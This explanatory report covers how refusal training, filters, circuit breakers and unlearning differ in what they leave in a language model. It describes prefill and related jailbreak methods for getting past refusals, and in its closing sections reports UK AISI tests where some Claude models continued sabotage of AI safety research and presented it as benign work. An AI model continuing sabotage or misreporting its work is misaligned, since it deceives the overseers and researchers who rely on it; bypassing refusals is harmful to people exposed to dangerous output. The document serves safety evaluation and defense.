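# Blocking a behavior or removing the ability behind it: what AI safety interventions leave in the model

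## What is the difference between blocking a behavior and removing the ability behind it?

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to written requests. They learn from very large collections of human writing, some of which could help a reader make a weapon or break into a computer network. To reduce this risk, developers train models to decline harmful requests, run separate programs that screen requests and responses, and sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model entirely. These safeguards all reduce how often harmful answers reach users, but they differ in what they leave in the model. A test that only counts harmful answers cannot detect that difference.

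The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between efforts to keep harmful capabilities from arising and training that makes models resist misuse even when they have dangerous knowledge. In this report, a gate is an intervention that stops a behavior from starting, continuing or reaching the user while the ability behind it stays in the model. Removal is a change after which recovering the ability takes at least as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

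### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps, which the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) derive as the chain rule. For a request x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

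P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer that begins with an apology is likely to continue differently from one that begins with a list of materials. If a user could type the first ten words of the answer, the model would compute the eleventh exactly as if it had written those ten itself.

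The calculation runs through a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the network's weights as the strengths of these connections, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Once training ends, the weights stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers the units compute while processing a text, and they change with every text. An ability therefore persists in the weights but becomes visible only when a text produces activations that draw on it, which may not happen in millions of conversations.

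Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and it learns a broad range of information. In the later stage, often called post-training, they refine the model with demonstrations of good answers and with rewards for outputs that human raters prefer. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

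Researchers disagree about how much ability a model gains after pretraining. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches them little more than which format to use with users. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the dispute to loose terms such as "knowledge". They also note the critics' objection that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of later training. Both sides could accept that a model has usually learned its chemistry or programming well before it is trained to decline questions about them, and the argument about blocking needs only this weaker claim. Refusal training therefore need not disturb the knowledge the model already has.

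### Propensity and competence

Propensity is how likely a model is to start a behavior in given circumstances. Competence is its ability to carry out the behavior once it starts, including the knowledge it uses to do so. A locksmith has the competence to burgle a house but probably very little propensity to do it.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities and propensities as hidden properties that an evaluator has to infer from behavior, but they model the two mathematically in different ways. In their framework, more of a capability always raises the chance of success at a task that requires it, while a propensity such as risk aversion has an ideal range, and a model can fail by being above or below it. They also say that existing tests of propensity often confuse it with capability, or with whatever mechanism makes the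 model refuse.

Refusals can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. A model that declines every question in a chemistry exam scores zero, whether or not it could answer them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses an old distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully demonstrating it. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (published in English at artificialintelligenceact.eu), evaluation teams should have the time and staff to find refusals that might artificially lower a capability estimate. They should also have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations.

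To answer a question about repairing a pump, a model needs both facts about the pump and the general skills to interpret the question, order the steps and write them down clearly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a work on models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to separate such components. It scores a model on a step unaided, then again with the correct results of the earlier steps supplied. If the score jumps, the weakness was in the earlier steps. By analogy, a model that fails a question unaided but succeeds when given the missing facts has lost the knowledge but kept the general skills. Attempts at removal mostly target knowledge, because harmless requests also require those skills and a model without them would be useless.

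### Two factors behind one harmful answer

For a harmful answer to appear, two things ordinarily have to happen. The model has to open in a compliant way, and the text after the opening has to be good enough to use. The product rule of probability joins them:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(usable rest, given that opening)

The probability of a compliant opening is a propensity. The probability of a usable rest depends largely on competence. (The same rule appears in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) with a different first stage, namely whether the response settles the conflict in its prompt one way or the other.)

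Suppose two hypothetical models receive the same dangerous request. Model A can answer it, but the behavior is blocked. It starts to comply once in a thousand attempts, and what follows is usable nine times in ten, so its rate of harmful answers is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%. Model B has lost the ability but still agrees to the request half the time. What follows is usable once in a hundred, so its rate is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%.

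In ordinary testing, which sends the request and counts the harmful answers, Model A gives less than a fifth as many harmful answers as Model B. If somebody supplies the compliant opening, the probability of that opening becomes 1 for both models, and the probability of a harmful answer becomes 90% for Model A and 1% for Model B.

A less direct change, such as rewording the request, can also reverse the ranking. If the new wording raised Model A's chance of a compliant opening above roughly one in 180, Model A would give harmful answers more often than Model B. If it raised that chance to one half, Model A would give harmful answers 45% of the time. Model B's rate cannot exceed 1% however the user phrases the request, as long as the chance of the rest of its answer being usable stays the same. Model A still produces less harm in settings where nobody can shift the opening, so Model B is not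 the better product everywhere.

More ordinary testing would not expose the problem, because the better the gate works, the less an ordinary test reveals about the ability behind it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses an approximation: if K attempts yield no successes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/K. If a thousand requests produce no harmful answer, a tester can therefore claim that the rate is below about 0.3%. Claiming a rate below 0.09% would take some 3,300 clean results. But Model A would open compliantly only about three times in 3,300 requests, so even this large test would provide almost no information about what it can do after a compliant opening.

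The formula is a simplification in one respect. It assumes that an answer which opens with a refusal stays harmless, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) documents answers that begin as refusals and then turn harmful. A complete version adds a term for them:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(usable rest, given that opening) + P(refusing opening) × P(harmful rest, given that refusal)

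*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* keeps both terms in its account of models that first choose and then act. The extra term, which covers harm after a refusal, can matter a lot for a model with a strong gate because nearly all its answers open with a refusal. If one in a thousand of Model A's refusals were followed by something harmful, its total rate of harm would rise from 0.09% to about 0.19%.

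A low chance that the rest of the answer is usable is also harder to interpret than the example suggests. Model B was assumed to score 1% because it had lost the ability. But a Model C could have the same two probabilities, including 1% when given the opening, with its knowledge intact, if some mechanism ruined the answer as soon as harmful content began to form. An investigator has to modify the weights to tell B from C.

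### Where each intervention acts

The table sorts the main interventions by when they take effect. Refusal training, circuit breakers and unlearning all change the model's weights, but they differ in when that change takes effect and in what the developer hopes it does to the ability.

| Where it acts | Intervention | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Input filter | A separate classifier reads the request and blocks or reroutes it | Gate |
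| Opening | Refusal training | Training lowers the chance of a compliant opening | Gate |
| Mid-answer | Circuit breaker | Training scrambles the model's internal state when harmful content begins to form, and the answer breaks down | Gate |
| Finished answer | Output filter | A separate classifier reads the answer and blocks or reroutes it | Gate |
| Weights | Unlearning | Further training tries to make a finished model lose specified knowledge | Aims at removal |
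| Training data | Data curation | Developers take dangerous material out before the model learns from it | Aims to keep the ability from forming |

The last column lists the purpose of each intervention. Whether unlearning achieves removal has to be tested and can't be inferred from its name. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, divides the methods called unlearning into those meant for removal and those meant only for suppression. The suppression methods, which are gates by the definitions above, can act on the input, the internal state or the output scores from which software draws the next token.

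Filters add a third probability to the two-factor formula, the chance that the request and answer get through, and leave the other two unchanged. An output filter that caught 99 of every 100 harmful answers would cut Model A's 90% to 0.9% without changing its weights, but only for people who use the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a filter.

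### Three ways to look behind a gate

Researchers have three main ways to bring out an ability that ordinary requests do not. The methods differ in what the experimenter holds fixed.

A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of its answer. In a prefill test, the tester fixes the request x and the first k tokens of the answer, y≤k, and the model generates the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) writes this as sampling from π(· | x, y≤k). A harmful and usable answer would show that the model had the ability all along and that its usual choice of opening had hidden it.

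In a continuation test, researchers give the model a fixed task history in which misconduct has already begun, and record whether the model continues the misconduct, stops or reports it. If the model continues, the result would show that a low rate of starting misconduct does not guarantee a low rate of continuing it.

In recovery fine-tuning, researchers fine-tune the model on a fixed set of examples with a fixed training budget, then measure how much of the blocked or unlearned ability returns. If the ability returns with much less training than a model without it would need, that would show it was still in the weights.

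Each design can mislead. A long prefill may contain some of the dangerous knowledge, which makes the answer weaker evidence of the model's own ability. A tester may also write a compliant opening that the model would rarely produce, and the continuation may be better or worse than it would be after the model's own opening. In a continuation test, it is often already clear that the model can do the task, so the result mainly measures its propensity to do it in unusual circumstances.

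The training examples used in recovery fine-tuning might teach the ability afresh. Experimenters therefore test the model on items left out of the fine-tuning, a measure that *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls held-out relearn accuracy. The paper also points out that the rise in score after fine-tuning is hard to compare between methods that started from different scores. A method that had suppressed the knowledge only slightly would show a small rise, and might look robust for that reason alone.

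### What would count as removal

Removing an ability does not require a score of zero, because a model that had never seen the dangerous material might still answer some questions correctly by reasoning from what it learned elsewhere. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that didn't know the answers would score about 25% by guessing. A model that scored 5% would need some internal trace of the right option to avoid it so reliably, so its score would be evidence that the knowledge was still there.

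*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the two terms by their ideal results. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, and ideally produces the model that developers would have got by leaving those examples out. Unlearning removes a whole behavior or concept, and ideally produces a model that never trained on any instance of it. For example, if developers leave two circles out of a data set of shapes and retrain, the new model still gets those circles right because plenty of other circles remain in the data. To unlearn circles, they would have to match a model trained without any circles.

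For dangerous abilities, the comparison has to be with the model that never saw any instance of the behavior, because deleting the effect of ten papers on a subject does little if a hundred others teach the same thing. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list every instance of a behavior in a large data set, so this ideal comparison model may be impossible to train. An experimenter has to use an approximation, such as a model trained without any of the relevant material that developers could find.

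The comparison becomes more useful when it concerns cost. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built a measure for the argument about pretraining that carries over well. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it with access to a model's weights θ. What the model contains about the task is the saving:

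I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that solves school mathematics from scratch would presumably be very long. It can be much shorter if it uses a pretrained model, and the difference in length measures what the model contributes. An intervention has completely removed the ability if the treated model shortens the program no more than a model that never had the ability.

Removal comes in degrees mainly because the amount of training needed to recover an ability varies continuously. Suppose that reaching some level of skill takes 10 training examples for a model behind a gate, 2,000 for a model after unlearning, and 50,000 for a model that never had the ability. (These figures are also invented.) The unlearned model has lost some of the ability, since it needs 200 times as many examples as the gated model, but it has kept some too, since starting from nothing takes 25 times as many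 examples again. Calling the ability "removed" or "not removed" would leave out most of this information. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) applies this idea by scoring a treated model on how long relearning takes. The delay reflects both how badly the model performs at the start and how hard it is for the training procedure to restore the ability, so two models that start out performing equally badly can differ in how much they have forgotten.

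Any such figure is only an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program. In practice, one can only find a program that works and conclude that the shortest is no longer than that. Similarly, recovering an ability with little fine-tuning proves that it was still within reach, but if an attempt fails, someone may still find an easier method.

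How thoroughly a developer needs to remove an ability also depends on who might try to recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale of removal. The weakest form is behavioral suppression, which holds only under standard conditions and only against people who can do no more than send requests. In the middle of the scale, the knowledge is weakened inside the model but still present. The strongest form is true forgetting, which would hold even against someone with full access to the weights. The survey describes true forgetting as an open challenge for large models and defines it as equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the chosen examples. By the standard of Triantafillou and colleagues, that is still only untraining unless the chosen examples include every instance of the behavior in the data.

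## Why does refusal fail when the first words of the answer are supplied?

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answer to a harmful request. If somebody else writes a different beginning, the model often goes on from it much as it would have done without the training. Several groups had exploited this weakness before Qi and colleagues gave it a name, shallow safety alignment, and its first full statement, in a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference. ("Alignment" here means the training that makes a model behave as its developers want, and an aligned model is one that has had it.)

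The main experiments compare small aligned models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families with their base versions, which have only been pretrained. The requests come from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 classifies each answer as harmful or not.

### What refusal training changes

The aligned models refuse in nearly fixed words. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues placed refusal openings like these at the start of the base models' answers. Without an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when the answer began with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the corresponding figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do what they declined,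 and models learn that pattern in pretraining. Refusal training can therefore make a model behave well just by making a few opening words more likely.

To find out whether the developers' training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the difference between the models one token at a time. They collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. At each position k they gave the aligned and the base model the same request x and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

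D(k) = D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y<k) )

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. For both families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. So the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does once it is well into a harmful answer.

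A prefill test with the opening tokens of those harmful answers shows the same thing in behavior. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned model, gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening. The share of harmful answers rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, which make up only a few words, too few to teach the model much about the subject. The rate at 40 tokens was fairly close to the base model's 68.6%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the base model wrote its own openings.

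### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this failure to how the model is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people have written, and people don't naturally write answers that give the first step of a harmful procedure and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

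Their illustration is an extreme version of Model A in which the first harmful token has probability 0, but the rest of the harmful answer has probability 1 once that token is supplied.

Two papers from 2026 look for the cause in the gradient, which is used in training to calculate how much to adjust each weight and in which direction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue whatever text it has already begun. Under the paper's definition, for any ε > 0, however small, there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε.

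Training changes a model little on tokens it already predicts confidently. In ordinary fine-tuning, a token with probability p contributes an error of −log p, and the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a 10% chance, the push is 0.9. If it gives a word later in the refusal a 99% chance, the push is 0.01, a ninetieth as much. Training therefore mainly teaches the model to start a refusal, which it completes using what it had already learned. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rejected answers contain the later parts of harmful text, so the method could in principle discourage them, but the base model predicts those parts confidently too, and the push against them is also weak.

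Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption by measuring next-token probabilities in two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off. The researchers consider a probability around 0.5 already high for open-ended language, where many different words could come next, and they present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. But when p is 0.5, the push is still 0.5. The mathematics predicts that the gradient almost vanishes, while the measurements suggest that it only gets smaller. The shrinking gradient therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

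Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches the same conclusion by a different route. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Young considers a training goal with two parts, one that penalizes expected harm and one that penalizes departure from the base model:

H(θ) = λ · E[Harm(y)] + D_KL( P_θ ‖ P_base )

Let h_t be the expected harm given the first t tokens of an answer. Young proves that position t's contribution to the gradient of expected harm is the covariance between h_t and a term describing how the model's weights affect the choice of token there. Roughly, the model learns about harm from a position only if different tokens there would lead to different amounts of harm.

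At the first position, the choice of token can greatly change the expected harm of the answer. A refusal might lead to an expected harm near 0 and a compliant opening to 0.9. Thirty tokens into a compliant answer, nearly every likely next token leaves the expected harm at about 0.9, so the choice among them provides almost no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point at which the text so far has settled the harm of the whole answer. Beyond it, the harm gradient is exactly zero, and only the pull toward the base model remains. Longer training or more data of the same sort would not help, because a shallow model is optimal for this training objective.

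The exact theorem assumes that the opening completely determines whether the response is harmful, which is false when harm follows a refusal. Young also proves a version for cases where the opening only partly determines harm. Let I_t be the share of the variation in harm that position t accounts for. Then the gradient at t grows no faster than the square root of I_t, and, when λ is small, the trained model's divergence from the base model at t is at most of order λ² I_t. This fits the curve that Qi and colleagues measured, which is high at the first positions and low at later ones.

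*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients in any training that predicts text in sequence, partly because they come from shorter chains of calculation and partly because they influence every later prediction. This may contribute, but it would apply equally to training on cookery or tax law, so it explains less than the other accounts about why refusal in particular stops so early.

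### Training the model to turn back

If ordinary data contain no examples of a model recovering from a harmful start, a developer can write some. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training raises π(r | x, h≤k), the probability of the refusal given the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above 0, the text is incoherent because the harmful instructions break off and an apology follows. The model also trained on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers, so that it would keep its usual behavior elsewhere.

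On the prefill test, retraining cut the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 tokens supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The retrained model also held up better against other methods. An automated search for text that makes the model comply when added to a request succeeded on 18.4% of the HEx-PHI requests, down from 36.5%. Varying the settings that control how software draws each token produced harmful answers to 11.3%, down from 54.9%. The retrained model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

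Young's theory helps to show what this sort of training does. Young adds a penalty for failing to turn back when the answer has already gone wrong, which creates a gradient at positions where there was none. Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form. If the base model would begin to turn back at some position with probability p₀, the trained model does so with probability

p* = σ( logit(p₀) + β )

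where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), σ is its inverse, and β is the strength of the penalty at that position. For example, a base model that would turn back 1% of the time does so about 60% of the time if β is 5, but only about 6% of the time if β is 1.8. In Young's scheme β can shrink with distance from the start, and protection then fades with depth.

Under the same solution, the tokens that do not lead back to a refusal keep the same probabilities relative to one another. This kind of training adds a second point of refusal later in the answer, but does not change how the model ranks the continuations past that point.

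*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, similarly finds in practice that harmful continuations can remain highly ranked beneath a refusal after recovery training. The paper proposes training a model to match the ranking of possible next tokens in the desired behavior as well as their probabilities. Its method, PRESTO, regularizes attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, to weaken the influence of harmful text in the prefill on what follows. On three open-weight models, PRESTO improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for harmful answers, by a factor of up to 4.7 in the paper's own test. This considerably strengthens the block on harmful answers, but the model may still be able to produce them, because paying less attention to a harmful passage doesn't necessarily remove knowledge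 of its subject.

Depth may also be the wrong aim, or at least not enough. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in an otherwise normal refusal and had the model continue from there. Even after a long stretch of refusal, the passage could turn the answer harmful. A model that has learned to return to refusing after harmful text in its first hundred tokens may not do so when the text appears later. To address this, they search for the inserted passages that the current model handles worst and train it to return to the refusal after them. This improved results on their own test and was competitive with other defenses against ordinary prefills. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also train from compromised states. They create these states by randomly suppressing part of the model's internal refusal signal during training, so that the model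 has to rebuild it.

### Reusing the refusal signal later in the answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer supplied text. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write long answers to harmful requests, averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and used the first d tokens of each answer as a prefill for other models. They then searched each model's next 50 tokens for words typical of a refusal.

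On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill cut refusal from about 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from May 2025, refused more often when prefills were short, but its refusal rate was below 25% at 100 tokens. Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed also helped, but it too failed as the prefills grew longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the failure point further into the answer, which leads to a race between deeper training and longer prefills.

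Zhang and colleagues' own remedy does not change the model's weights. In a chat, special tokens mark where the model's turn begins, and refusal training has taught the model to decide at that marker whether to refuse. They found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. In the first version of their method, software periodically copies the unfinished answer, for instance every 100 tokens, inserts the marker in the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the answer continues. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500-token prefills.

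The second version reads the activations at the inserted marker instead of waiting for a written refusal. It passes them to a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In the validation data, probes at the marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, and were consistently more accurate than probes at the last token the model had written. The table gives the refusal rates for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on four sets of requests after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens.

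| Defense | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Marker inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe at the marker | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The probe's result rules out one explanation of the prefill failure, namely that the model has lost track of what it is writing about. Information about the harmfulness of the text is present in the activations while the harmful text is coming out. A probe alone could not show that this information affects behavior, since a classifier may read off something the model makes no use of. The marker experiment closes some of that gap, because the same insertion often changes what the model writes. (A later section looks at where refusal sits inside the model.)

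Each check takes only roughly 25 milliseconds, however long the answer, and the probe stopped almost no harmless answers. A few harmful tokens may still reach the user before a check. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, and Zhang and colleagues concede that anyone who runs their own copy of a model can switch the checks off.

In October 2026, researchers were still describing refusal in current models as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) proposed that month that the model decide whether to refuse before it starts to answer. The model first writes an assessment, then a token that records its decision, and then the answer. The decision therefore no longer depends on the first word of a refusal. The trained model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart is spread across the assessment and peaks around the decision. It then gradually disappears, so the two models behave alike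 again after the decision, whichever way it went.

### Prefills in Claude models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models, where a tester can put any text in the answer. With a closed model, the developer decides whether outsiders can do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes two forms of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the tester writes the beginning of an answer and the model has to finish it, as in the experiments above. In a full-turn prefill, the tester inserts complete earlier turns written as if by the model, which then writes a new turn. Anthropic calls the partial form more powerful and says it is not generally available to external users for Claude Opus 4.6 and all newer models.

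The card scores full-turn prefill susceptibility as part of an automated audit. One AI model, the investigator, probes the model being tested in about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios, and another model scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. A session gets a score for prefill susceptibility only if the investigator used a prefill. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards around them, scored about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to continue misconduct that the prefill presented as the model's own idea. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though it improved on most other measures of alignment.

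These scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, and Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models. They suggest that resistance to prefills does not always improve along with other measures. Mythos 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8 and much better than Sonnet 4.6 on cooperation with misuse as a whole, but on prefills it was back at Sonnet 4.6's level.

Disabling partial-turn prefill, which lets users write the start of the model's answer, is a sensible precaution. Like a filter, though, it doesn't change the model's weights, and it works only while the developer controls access to the model.

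### What a prefill test can establish

Success with a prefill shows surviving competence only if the opening was too short to supply the answer and the answer is really usable.

Qi and colleagues' 5-token prefills were certainly too short to supply much of the answer. Their evidence that the answers were usable is weaker, because GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, not whether the instructions would work. The result shows that the model can still produce harmful kinds of text, but someone would need to check the content to establish that it has dangerous expertise. The refusal rates in *Any-Depth Alignment* show that refusal has stopped working, but they are even weaker evidence of expertise. A model that knew no chemistry would count as not refusing if it continued a chemistry answer with confident nonsense, and a 500-token prefill may already have supplied much of the answer.

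A low rate of harmful answers after a prefill is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show that the ability is gone. The retrained Llama model gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the prefilled requests, but to 18.4% of requests that carried extra text found by automated search. Recovery training had taught it to turn back from harmful text already in its answer, but had protected it less against other attacks. The mismatch between attacks was larger for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues found that when one method was used to rewrite the request, the model with recovery training gave harmful answers 94% of the time, against 92% for the ordinary model.

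The training also makes removal an unlikely explanation. The model learned when to refuse from the 256 recovery examples, none of which targeted the facts behind the harmful answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 46.3% before the training and 46.6% after. MMLU does not cover most of the knowledge needed to answer HEx-PHI's prompts, so the similar scores are only indirect evidence that the model kept that knowledge.

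The linear probe made Gemma refuse without changing its weights. With the probe running, Gemma refused after practically every 500-token prefill, compared with at most 1.3% of the time without it. A tester who saw only the outputs might have wrongly concluded that the model could no longer produce harmful answers.

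## Do models carry on with sabotage that is already under way?

Refusal training deals with harm that a user asks for. Models now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, and an agent can do harm that nobody requested. For instance, if a company asks an agent to prepare data for making a future model safer, the agent might secretly spoil the data. Sabotage like this takes many steps, so, as with a prefilled answer, a model that never starts it might still continue it once it is under way.

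In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied both whether models start sabotage and whether they continue sabotage already under way. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

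### Two tests of the same models

The scenarios build on an earlier study by the same group, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which had models act as research assistants inside an AI company. The group varied the goal of the research (such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself), the activity (such as generating training data or choosing a monitor), whether the tested model was itself the subject of the research, and whether a user was present. Each task gave the model chances to do the work badly on purpose. The group found no sabotage by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Opus 4.5.

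The April study placed models in 297 scenarios, each with a task to complete without human help. In the unprompted test, the model began with a clean history. For the continuation test, a separate model generated realistic histories in which the reasoning and actions showed an intent to sabotage the research. The researchers cut these histories at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own earlier work. Other language models, checked by human reviewers, then graded whether the tested model disclosed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

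None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but UK AISI reviewed them by hand and attributed them to grading errors. Finding no cases in 297 runs would put the true rate below about 1% by the 3/K approximation, where K is the number of runs, though only for scenarios like these.

In the continuation test, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. For continuations in which the supplied history already contained reasoning about sabotage, Kirk and colleagues also compared the model's reasoning with the output it gave the user. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often.

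### Later models

UK AISI repeated the tests for Anthropic's system cards, with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 in July. It also reran the tests on the released versions of the older models, and used new methods to make the simulated environment more realistic. The table gives the share of cases in which each model actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | April | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
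| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | | |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | | 1% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Mythos 5 | | 14% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | | | 0.1% |

All the models in the June and July rounds still had a rate of zero in the unprompted test. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 lists no section on these tests.

The rate at which Mythos Preview continued sabotage fell from 7% to 2% between April and June. Both the model version and the test environment had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either, and comparisons are safest within a single round of testing. Mythos 5 continued sabotage about eight times as often as Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Opus 5 continued it in only 2 of 1,482 samples.

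The share of covert continuations was steadier. In June, reasoning and output disagreed in 69% of the relevant cases for Mythos 5 and 68% for Mythos Preview, close to the 65% in April. The corresponding figures were 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8, but these probably rest on very few transcripts. If the June test was about as large as the July one, a continuation rate of 1% amounts to some 15 cases. (The July card gives much lower rates of disagreement, including 15.6% for Mythos 5, apparently as a share of a wider set of cases.)

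### A check at the start or a lasting disposition

Mythos 5 never started sabotage in these scenarios but continued it in 14% of cases, which suggests that part of what restrains it acts at the start. The Llama model in the prefill test was similar, but a few supplied words were enough to make it comply with many requests. Mythos 5 had a whole history of sabotage to continue from and still did not actively continue in 86% of cases, so something usually restrained it in the middle of the task as well.

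The results suggest that Opus 5 has a disposition against sabotage that hardly depends on how the task began. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic rates Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and development. The two models started sabotage at the same rate, but their continuation rates differed by a factor of about 100, which a test of starting alone would have missed.

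Both readings depend on what models do in the cases where they don't continue the sabotage. A model might report it, or it might finish the task competently and leave the earlier damage in place. A low rate of active continuation is consistent with either.

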